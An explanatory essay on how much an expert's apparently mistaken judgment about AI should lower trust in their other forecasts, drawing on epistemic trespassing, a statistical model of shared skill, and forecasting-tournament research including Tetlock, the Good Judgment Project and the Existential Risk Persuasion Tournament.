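Ballantyne considers three ways experts might defend a confident answer to such a question. They could say that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own field's evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He thinks these defences seldom work. Outsiders are badly placed to dismiss another field, and if one field's evidence were conclusive, it would be hard to explain why the debate continues. He compares experts who say their skills carry over to a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied it. We would want to hear the pianist play before believing the claim. Even experts whose skills do carry over may lack the other field's evidence. Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should usually be less confident, but leaves open by how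 much.

Trespassing can also reveal something about the trespasser. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) describes the Texas trial of Curtis Weeks, a prisoner with HIV who had spat in a guard's face. Weeks was charged with attempted murder, so it mattered whether saliva could transmit the virus. It can't, but a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, neither with formal training in infectious diseases, told the jury that it could. A specialist who directed research on HIV testified that nobody had ever shown this. The jury convicted Weeks, and his appeals failed.

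Satta argues that trespassing counts against a witness's trustworthiness as well as their reliability. Trespassing also suggests that no qualified expert may have been willing to make the same claim. The surgeon's testimony is weak evidence about their skill in setting bones, but it suggests that they are willing to speak with authority on subjects they haven't studied properly. A listener should therefore lower their trust in the surgeon's opinions on nutrition, for example, more than in those on fractures. Likewise, if the economist habitually trespasses, the listener should be more careful about the economist's views on medicine or war than about those on inflation.

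### Objections to fenced-off fields

One objection to Ballantyne's account is that fields overlap, and many experts work across the overlap every day. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the treating haematologist refuses because the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to survive one. The haematologist is right to overrule an expert on cancer treatment because both doctors know a good deal of general medicine. A hospital's lawyer may speak with authority about the legal criteria for brain death, but not about how to set a ventilator. On this view, a listener should trust a claim to the extent that the speaker already has the knowledge it requires. An economist is well placed to say whether productivity statistics would show a small effect of AI, but not whether AI systems will soon do most office work.

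In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the blogger Noah Smith asks who decides the boundaries of expertise. He points out that experts usually get their status from one another, so a group may occupy a subject without knowing much about it, which he calls epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists, who he says repeatedly promised tests that never came, and a school of macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to reality. If the official experts are squatters, an outsider's surprising claim may be better than theirs.

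Smith also lists outsiders who did well, including the mathematician John von Neumann in economics and the writer Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic when health agencies advised against them. He cites a study that asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough for people to wear. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups than for its own.

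The study is weak evidence for believing outsiders, because a novel idea isn't necessarily accurate. Somebody can try on a new kneepad and discard it if it doesn't work, so there is little harm in listening to a person who has many bad ideas and one good one. But nobody can test the economist's forecast for years, so the listener needs a source who is usually right. Smith makes the stronger point that whether skill transfers is an empirical question, with a different answer for each pair of fields. The courtroom maxim would be right only if every two subjects were completely connected, and the rule of confining distrust only if they had no connection at all.

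### Shared and specific skill

A simple statistical model allows for anything in between. Let $s_A$ be the economist's skill on AI and $s_I$ their skill on inflation. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average economist, so a score of 1 on either subject would be better than about 84 percent of economists. Each skill combines a part that helps on both subjects, $g$, with a part that helps on only one, $u$:

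$$s_A=\sqrt{c}\,g+\sqrt{1-c}\,u_A \qquad\qquad s_I=\sqrt{c}\,g+\sqrt{1-c}\,u_I$$

The shared part might include statistical training, honesty and a willingness to change one's mind. The part specific to AI might include knowing how companies train AI systems. In the model, $g$, $u_A$ and $u_I$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each skill then has a variance of $c + (1 - c) = 1$. Since the two skills share only $g$, their correlation is $c$. If $c$ is 0, skill on one subject doesn't help predict skill on the other, and if $c$ is 1, they are the same skill.

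Now suppose the listener lowers their estimate of the economist's skill on AI by 0.5 standard deviations. To find the effect on inflation, split $s_I$ into a part that skill on AI predicts and a remainder, *e*:

$$s_I=c\,s_A+e$$

The covariance between *e* and $s_A$ is *c* − *c* = 0. For normal distributions, this means they are independent, so evidence that bears only on the economist's skill on AI can't change the estimate of *e*. The estimate of skill on inflation therefore falls by *c* times the fall in the estimate for AI, or 0.5*c*. If *c* is 0.3, it falls by 0.15 standard deviations, and if *c* is 0.8, by 0.40.

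This assumes that economists differ as much in skill on inflation as they do on AI. If they differed only half as much on inflation, a standard deviation of skill there would be half as large, and so would the absolute effect.

The calculation also assumes that the listener knows nothing else about the economist's skill on inflation, but the listener has followed the economist's forecasts for years. We can treat this track record as a measurement of $s_I$ with random error of variance *v*. If one checked forecast has an error variance of 2, twenty independent ones together give *v* = 2/20 = 0.1.

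With *c* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.1, the record changes three quantities:

- The variance of skill on inflation falls from 1 to 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.091, because the listener now knows that skill quite precisely.
- The covariance between the two skills falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5/1.1, or 0.045.
- The variance of skill on AI falls only from 1 to 1 − 0.25/1.1, or 0.773, because a record on inflation is indirect evidence about AI.

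The fall on inflation for each unit of fall on AI is the covariance divided by the variance of skill on AI. That is 0.045/0.773, or about 0.059. If the estimate for AI again falls by 0.5, the estimate for inflation falls by about 0.03, compared with 0.25 when there was no record. In general,

$$\text{fall on inflation}=\text{fall on AI}\times\frac{c\,v}{1+v-c^2}$$

The table applies this formula to a fall of 0.5 on AI. The short record is equivalent to two checked forecasts and the long one to twenty.

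| Correlation between subjects (*c*) | Fall on inflation, no record | Short record (*v* = 1) | Long record (*v* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

A mistake about AI should barely lower the listener's trust in the economist's inflation forecasts, even when the two skills are closely related. The economist's long record already shows skill at forecasting inflation, so the mistake is mostly evidence of a weakness specific to AI. If one standard deviation of skill corresponds to 10 percentage points of reliability on both subjects, the listener's trust falls by 5 points on AI and by about 0.3 points on inflation.

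The same correlation determines how much trust the listener should have carried over from inflation to AI in the first place. If the record puts the economist one standard deviation above average on inflation, the best estimate for AI is only *c* standard deviations above average. A listener who defends the inflation forecasts by saying that AI is a completely different subject must therefore accept that the record gave little reason to trust the economist on AI.

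### Why the economist was wrong

Researchers have measured the correlation between skills for some pairs of fields, but an average over many people and many mistakes may not apply to this economist and this remark. How far distrust should spread depends on why the economist was wrong, if they were. Courts also separate the possible reasons. Under Just Security's draft, jurors would consider a witness's opportunity to observe events, training, conscious and unconscious bias, motive to lie and interest in the outcome. The table lists six causes that could explain a mistake about AI and growth.

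| Cause of the error | The economist's other claims that lose support | Claims that mostly keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing technical knowledge | What AI systems can do, how fast companies will adopt them, which jobs they will change | Inflation forecasts that don't depend on AI |
| Overconfidence | The stated certainty of any forecast, especially outside economics | The general direction of forecasts |
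| A general method, such as trend extrapolation | Forecasts for times when the past is a poor guide, including turning points in inflation | Forecasts for stable periods |
| Ideology | Claims that suit the same outlook, perhaps on taxes or regulation | Claims that are awkward for that outlook |
| Financial interest | Claims that could help the same client or investment | Claims in which no client has a stake |
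| Dishonesty | Anything that rests on the economist's word, including private data | Claims that others can check |

Confining distrust to one subject makes the most sense when the surprising judgment comes from missing technical knowledge. Even then, "inflation" and "AI" are too broad as categories. The economist's ignorance about AI could undermine a forecast that electricity prices will stay flat, if that forecast depends on how much power data centres will use. It probably wouldn't affect a forecast of rents.

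Ballantyne cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to be bad at noticing how little they know. If the economist is overconfident only for this reason, the overconfidence may disappear when they return to inflation. But if they are overconfident by temperament, the listener should treat all their forecasts as less certain than they sound. Their forecast of 3 percent inflation might still be the best single guess, but their claim that inflation will "definitely" stay below 4 percent deserves less weight.

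A bad general method can cause errors in fields that seem unrelated. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which researchers told middle school students that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, then asked how old the captain was. The question was mixed in with ordinary mathematics problems, and about three-quarters of the students gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that you add in problems like this. The students applied a skill where it didn't belong, which psychologists call overzealous transfer.

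An economist who extends past trends may be doing something similar. This method predicts inflation well when prices are rising steadily, so it could produce an excellent track record over a calm decade. It would fail when inflation suddenly took off, for the same reason it might fail on AI. A listener who suspects this cause should check how accurate the economist's forecasts were at past turning points, because average accuracy could hide the problem.

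A financial interest doesn't imply dishonesty. An economist who advises a company may come to share its views without saying anything they don't believe. Just Security's draft says that jurors needn't reject testimony because a witness has an interest in the case, or accept it because the witness has none. If the economist's client would gain if people believed AI won't matter, the listener should discount the economist's claims about AI, and perhaps about competition policy, but their forecast of food prices may be as reliable as before.

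Deliberate lying justifies the widest distrust, which is why the courtroom maxim applies only to deliberate lies. But a person may lie about one thing for a specific reason and be truthful about everything else. A lie the economist told for a small reward is a stronger reason to distrust their other claims than one told under great pressure, because it suggests that it takes little to make them lie.

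### Dividing belief among several explanations

The listener will rarely know which cause is the right one, but can give each a probability and update it after hearing the remark. In the example below, the economist has either no particular weakness or exactly one of three. The second column shows how likely the listener thought each possibility was before the remark, and the third shows how likely an economist of that kind would be to make the remark. All the figures are guesses a listener might make.

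| What the economist is like | Probability before | Chance of making the remark | Product | Probability after | Reliability on AI | Reliability on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular weakness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Lacks technical knowledge | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Extrapolates trends | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Dishonest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

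Dividing each product by their total, 0.20, gives the new probabilities. Missing knowledge is now the most likely explanation, at 45 percent. The probability of dishonesty hasn't changed, because the remark was just as likely to come from a dishonest economist as it was overall.

Trust on each subject is the average of the reliabilities in its column, weighted by the probabilities. It falls from 0.69 to 0.64 on AI and from 0.90 to 0.885 on inflation. The fall on inflation is 0.3 times the fall on AI, as in the earlier model with *c* at 0.3 and no record. Here, though, the correlation comes from the explanations and how much each one matters for inflation, so the listener doesn't have to guess it.

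Now suppose the listener learns that one of the economist's clients would profit if people believed the remark. The chance that a dishonest economist would make the remark rises from 0.20 to 0.90, so the probability that this economist is dishonest rises to 33 percent. Trust falls to 0.60 on AI and 0.81 on inflation, each about nine percentage points below where it started. The remark is the same in both versions, but in the second the distrust spreads almost fully to inflation.

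A long record on inflation would limit this damage, as it did in the model of shared skill. Suppose the listener also knows, before the remark, that 18 of the economist's last 20 inflation forecasts were right. An economist with a reliability of 0.95 is about 61 times as likely to produce that record as one with a reliability of 0.60, so the probability of dishonesty starts at 0.2 percent instead of 10 percent. Even taking the client's interest into account, the remark lowers trust on inflation only from 0.94 to 0.92.

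The record is much weaker evidence against trend extrapolation. An economist with no particular weakness is only about 1.4 times as likely to get 18 out of 20 forecasts right as one who extrapolates trends and has a reliability of 0.80. After the remark about AI and the news about the client, the listener should put the probability that the economist relies too heavily on trends at 17 percent, about twice what it was before.

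The record is also evidence of honesty only if a dishonest economist would have made worse inflation forecasts. An economist who lies only when a client pays for it might have forecast inflation honestly for twenty years because no client cared about the answer. If the economist has just started advising a bond fund, which gains or loses money when expectations of inflation change, those twenty years are much weaker evidence that the next forecast will be honest.

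## Whether skill in one field carries over to another

In the model of shared skill, the listener had to guess the correlation between skill on AI and skill on inflation. Psychologists have measured something similar by scoring the same people's forecasts on different topics. Most of their questions were about politics and economics over the next few months or years, so the results are only a rough guide to how much to trust an economist's view of what AI will be like in 2035.

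### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting the forecasts he analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts, about 290 each. According to Jason Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between, and asked how likely each was.

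The experts in Tetlock's study forecast barely better, if at all, than well-informed people from other fields, and often worse than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, though they clearly beat undergraduates. Each expert answered questions both inside and outside their specialty, and Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they were not noticeably more accurate in their own field.

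That comparison of averages doesn't show whether the same people did well both inside and outside their specialty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists the correlations that Tetlock found. Experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. For discrimination, which is how well someone's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't, the correlation was 0.31. Skill carried over somewhat better from short-term to long-term forecasts, with correlations of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination.

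Tetlock thought that style of thinking, more than specialist knowledge, separated good forecasters from bad ones. He called experts "hedgehogs" if they interpreted the world through one favourite theory and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and tolerated uncertainty. Foxes were usually more accurate, and the correlation between being a fox and being well calibrated was about 0.3. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that when a forecast failed, foxes revised their beliefs by 59 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialty, possibly because knowing more had made them less flexible.

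A listener could therefore check whether the economist uses the same theory to explain AI, inflation and everything else. A well-known economist deserves extra caution, because the more famous experts Tetlock studied tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

Some people have used the book as a reason to ignore experts altogether. In *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that citing it to dismiss experts' warnings about Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

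### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers who entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set the questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the volunteers, who answered up to 199 questions over two years. The questions, which stayed open for an average of 109 days, included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device and whether a rating agency would downgrade Greece's debt.

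Forecasting skill was surprisingly stable. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, and the best stayed ahead by about half a standard deviation for the rest of the two years. People who did well on questions about one region also tended to do well on questions about others. A single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation between forecasters.

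Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people score across questions, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. That sounds as if one forecast should predict the next quite well, but alpha rises with the number of questions. For *k* questions whose scores have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with each other, it is approximately

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

An alpha of 0.88 implies an average correlation between any two questions of only about 0.04 if there are 199 questions, and about 0.06 if there are 121, the number the average volunteer attempted. We can therefore learn very little from one bad forecast about how the same person will do on another question, although we can learn a lot from a hundred forecasts. This is a further reason not to conclude much from the economist's single remark.

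The single factor may also reflect working conditions as well as personal skill. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and gave some training in probability, and both groups were more accurate. A good team helps its members on questions about every region, which makes their skill look more general than it is.

Atanasov and Himmelstein avoid this problem by reporting on 515 volunteers who worked alone. When researchers split each person's questions randomly into two halves, scores on the two halves correlated at 0.75. But random halves contain much the same mix of topics, so this figure measures how reliable the scores are, not how well skill carries over from one topic to another.

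Estimates of how stable forecasting performance is over time vary more. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein report 0.37 and 0.44 for people's positions on the project's leaderboards. The leaderboards gave people a typical score for any question they skipped, which made forecasters look more alike and probably explains part of the difference. In a later tournament, the correlation between people's performance on two sets of questions was 0.36 for 326 volunteers and 0.54 for 547 people recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks.

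Each year, the project also put the top 2 percent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years, across hundreds of questions on many topics. People chosen for an exceptional score usually do less well the next time because some of their success was luck. The new teams may have helped offset this decline.

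Effort predicted forecasters' accuracy better than intelligence or knowledge did. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 with how often people updated their forecasts and 0.30 with time spent deliberating, compared with 0.22 for a combined measure of intelligence and about 0.2 for each of two tests of political knowledge. Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs hardly predicted accuracy, at least when people rated themselves on it. An economist who revises an inflation forecast every month but answers a question about AI without much thought may be using very little of what makes the inflation forecasts good.

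### Other tests of good judgment

Superforecasters also do well on some tasks that don't involve predicting events. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave two online surveys to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates, with about 340 people in each survey. Participants assigned probabilities to phrases such as "likely", chose which evidence would be most informative and solved problems with Bayes' rule. In one problem, they had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Forty percent of superforecasters came within a percentage point of the right answer, compared with 18 percent of ordinary forecasters and 11 percent of undergraduates. Among those who got it wrong, superforecasters were about as far off as everyone else.

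Correlations between the skills ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. When the researchers combined each person's results into one score, its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Correcting for measurement error raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.84. The researchers suggested that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought.

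The high figures come from comparing very different groups. The superforecasters had all finished university, while the undergraduates were about 20 and had no forecasting experience, so the combined score partly reflects age and education. A listener comparing two professional economists should expect a much weaker relationship. But the average of 0.20 is probably too low, because a few short tasks measure each skill imprecisely.

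### When experts can learn from experience

An expert's skill also depends on whether anyone can become skilled in the field. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors in intuition, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree when they wrote a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid clues about what will happen and the person has had enough opportunity to learn those clues, which usually requires prompt and accurate feedback.

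A nurse on a ward for newborns sees many sick infants and soon finds out which ones had infections. A stock trader also gets quick feedback, but if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among chess masters, test pilots, astronomers, accountants, livestock judges and insurance analysts. The review found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts.

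Nurses, physicians and auditors have been found to perform well at some of their tasks and poorly at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century physician often thought he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he examined their tongues to check. The patients did fall ill, but only because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between examinations.

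Official inflation figures come out every month, so an economist who forecasts inflation has many chances to notice mistakes. A forecast of AI's effect on growth by 2035 will have one result to check against, years from now, and earlier technologies may be poor guides to it. The two conditions are about intuition, and economists also use explicit models, but they need data to test those too. A good record on inflation could therefore come from years of feedback that nobody has had on AI.

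By the same reasoning, if the forecast about AI fails, that is little reason to trust the economist less. Failing at a task is weak evidence about a person's ability when nobody can be skilled at it. Kahneman and Klein blame the failures of Tetlock's experts on the task, because they consider long-term political history too complex to forecast. They illustrate this by asking what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

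"Impossible" is probably too strong, since Tetlock's better short-term forecasters also did better on long-term questions. Caution may explain some of that, because people who avoid extreme probabilities are usually better calibrated, even about things they can't foresee. But caution alone wouldn't explain the 0.44 correlation for discrimination, because a forecaster who is equally cautious about everything can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

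### Training one skill to improve another

Psychologists have also tested whether learning one skill improves unrelated ones, an effect they call far transfer. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training, which is practice at holding information in mind while using it. On average, the training appeared to bring small to moderate improvements in children's thinking skills and schoolwork. But the effects were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those that gave the comparison group another activity, and Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer is rare.

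Training studies bear only indirectly on trust in experts. Chess masters are more intelligent on average than other people, even if chess didn't make them so, perhaps because intelligent people are more likely to persist with the game. Two skills can therefore be correlated even if practicing one doesn't improve the other. The listener only needs to know whether economists who forecast inflation well also tend to judge AI well, whatever the reason.

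The studies do count against any claim by the economist that years of practice with inflation have sharpened their judgment of everything. Training can help across many topics if it teaches the task itself, as the Good Judgment Project's course in probability did. But Ballantyne and Dunning argue in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that even general critical-thinking skills transfer well to a new field only when people are familiar with that field.

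### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Feeling like an expert can make people claim knowledge they can't have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how familiar they were with financial terms, some of which were invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, regardless of how much they really knew. Warning participants that some terms were invented didn't weaken this relationship.

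*Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015) describes another of the experiments, in which some participants took an easy geography quiz and others took a hard one. The easy quiz made participants feel more expert, and they were more likely to say they knew places that didn't exist. This is better evidence that feeling expert causes the false claims, because the researchers changed the feeling without teaching anyone geography.

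A later paper by the same researchers, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), reports that people who think they are experts overclaim more, but people who really are experts overclaim less. Real expertise protected more against overclaiming among people who also thought highly of their own expertise. This supports the original result about self-perceived experts, though a replication by a different team would be stronger evidence.

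Overclaiming also depends on the subject. People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed mainly about biology. So the economist is most likely to overclaim about AI if they see its effect on growth as an ordinary economics question, and may be more careful if they regard AI as someone else's field.

### AI models as forecasters

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that AI models' forecasts averaged 63.2 on health and 49.1 on culture, on its scale. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), every model did better on politics than on economics. Neither result shows how strongly skill in one subject correlates with skill in another, because the questions in some subjects may have been easier. To estimate that correlation, one would need to know whether the models that beat the others on health also beat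 them on culture.

Skill can vary widely within one broad subject. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives average scores within medicine ranging from 0.14 for translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, to 0.43 for fibrosis research. Each area had only about ten questions, so some of that gap could be chance.

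Models can also fail to use relevant information that they can produce when asked. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models did worse than weaker ones at forecasting some series of numbers. Labelling a series as COVID-19 data reversed this pattern, but labelling a series as hyperinflation made no difference. When the researchers asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, the models identified them in 46 of 48 tests. One model's response mentioned that a currency reform might stop Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s, but its forecast still extended the trend. A human expert who can explain how AI systems work might likewise leave that knowledge out of a forecast.

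### How strong the correlation is

Tetlock's comparison of forecasts inside and outside a specialty comes closest to what the listener needs, but its correlations are probably too low. Luck affects every forecaster's score, so even if two skills were identical, the scores would not match perfectly. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the reliability of the scores, assuming that both sets are equally reliable:

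$$c=\frac{\text{observed correlation}}{\text{reliability}}$$

Correcting Tetlock's correlations for measurement error requires a reliability estimate from another source. Atanasov and Himmelstein put reliability at 0.67 for calibration and 0.74 for discrimination among the Good Judgment Project's independent volunteers. Using those figures raises the correlation from 0.39 to 0.58 for calibration and from 0.31 to 0.42 for discrimination. Tetlock's experts may have answered enough questions to make their scores more reliable than the volunteers', in which case the true values are closer to the uncorrected ones. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 therefore seems reasonable for forecasting skill in neighbouring fields. AI and inflation both involve economics, but technical knowledge of AI is far from anything Tetlock tested, so the lower half of the range is safer for the economist.

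The exact correlation between skill in the two fields matters little for this economist, who has a long record on inflation. Even at a correlation of 0.6, lowering the estimate of the economist's skill on AI by 0.5 standard deviations would lower the estimate for inflation by only about 0.04. For someone with no record on inflation, that estimate would fall by 0.30, twice as much as at a correlation of 0.3.

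Factual knowledge probably carries over less than calibration does. An economist can be as cautious about AI as about inflation without learning anything new, but can't work out how companies train AI systems from knowing how statisticians measure prices. The forecasting tournaments tested only people's knowledge of politics, so we can't use them to measure how knowledge of one field correlates with knowledge of another.

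The range of 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't apply to honesty. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers the same amount however accurate they were and ranked them publicly by accuracy, so they had little reason to say anything they didn't believe. The project's results therefore can't show whether people who are dishonest about one subject tend to be dishonest about others.

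## What an apparently wrong judgment about AI reveals

The listener objected to a forecast about 2035, which nobody can check yet. People also object to experts' failed forecasts, their claims about what AI systems can do today, and their advice about what governments or companies should do. "Wrong" means something different in each case, so the loss of trust should differ too.

A resolved forecast is one with a known outcome. If the forecaster said flatly that something wouldn't happen and it did, the forecast was false. But a forecaster who gave the event a 10 percent chance hasn't been proved wrong, because about one in ten events given that chance should happen. To decide whether 10 percent was a bad forecast, we have to compare it with other people's forecasts of the same event, or look at many of the forecaster's probabilities together.

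Until the outcome of a forecast is known, a listener can call it improbable but not false. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Even after those five years, the word "could" will make the warning hard to judge false. Some forecasts, such as one that AI will kill everyone, can never increase trust in the forecaster, because nobody would be left to give them credit if they were right.

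Anyone with access to an AI system can check a claim about how it works now, but the answer may depend on the version and the test. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet the performance of such tools can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Two people who disagree about whether AI reads X-rays better than doctors may both be right, one about a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) and the other about their local hospital.

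Judgments of value or policy are harder to call wrong. An economist who wants governments to tax AI heavily may be wrong about what AI will do, or may have drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow. Either mistake would be a reason to trust them a little less. However, if the listener shares all the economist's expectations but cares less about unemployment, their disagreement isn't evidence about the economist's reliability.

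### What forecasters expected in 2022

Some of the best evidence on resolved forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The tournament's 172 questions covered periods from the next few years to the end of the century, and participants tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

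Both the experts and the superforecasters badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four benchmarks, and the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
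| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, so the result was about 3.7 times more probable on the experts' view. A listener who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the right view of AI progress would now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79 percent. If AI had missed the gold, the odds would have moved to only 1.07 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters, because both groups expected a miss.

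The experts did better than the superforecasters in this comparison, but their forecast was still poor. Someone who had given the Olympiad result even odds in 2022 would now have a likelihood ratio of 5.8 over the experts and 22 over the superforecasters.

Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would be correct only if the four outcomes were independent on each group's view. But the same improvements in language models helped with all four, so a forecaster who learned that a model had beaten expectations on MATH would have thought success at the Olympiad more likely too. To combine the questions properly, we would need each group's probability for the Olympiad result given the other three results.

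At the opposite extreme, suppose that in every future where AI won gold, it also reached the other three scores. The probability of all four outcomes would then equal the probability of the gold alone, so the combined ratio would still be 3.7. The right figure probably lies between 3.7 and 65, and nearer the lower end, because the four outcomes have much in common.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The superforecasters, who had done worse on AI, were more accurate on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air collected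 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Anyone who dismissed the superforecasters' climate forecasts because of their Olympiad forecast would have rejected the more accurate group.

Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly, whereas predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

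The correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but for now it gives a listener almost no help in choosing between someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and someone who doesn't.

The test was weak because it used only 38 questions, many about events that hardly anyone expected. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent.

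### Errors that most people share

A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad gold a 2 percent chance made the same mistake as most of the other participants. Forecasters outside the tournament had also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI reached 50.3 percent on MATH, in the far tail of the range they had considered possible, and that their predictions were too low again in the follow-up contest. AI experts surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, thought it would take years before AI could write a high school history essay.

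It isn't clear who did worst in Steinhardt's contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the experts were further off than the forecasters, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters were furthest off. Both report that the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were too low.

An error that most competent people made is only weak evidence against any one of them. Suppose that 90 percent of good forecasters and 97 percent of poor ones dismissed the idea that AI would win an Olympiad gold by 2025. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.97, or 0.93, so a 0.90 probability that a forecaster is good falls to 0.89 if they dismissed it. If only 20 percent of good forecasters had dismissed it, the same mistake would have lowered that probability to 0.65.

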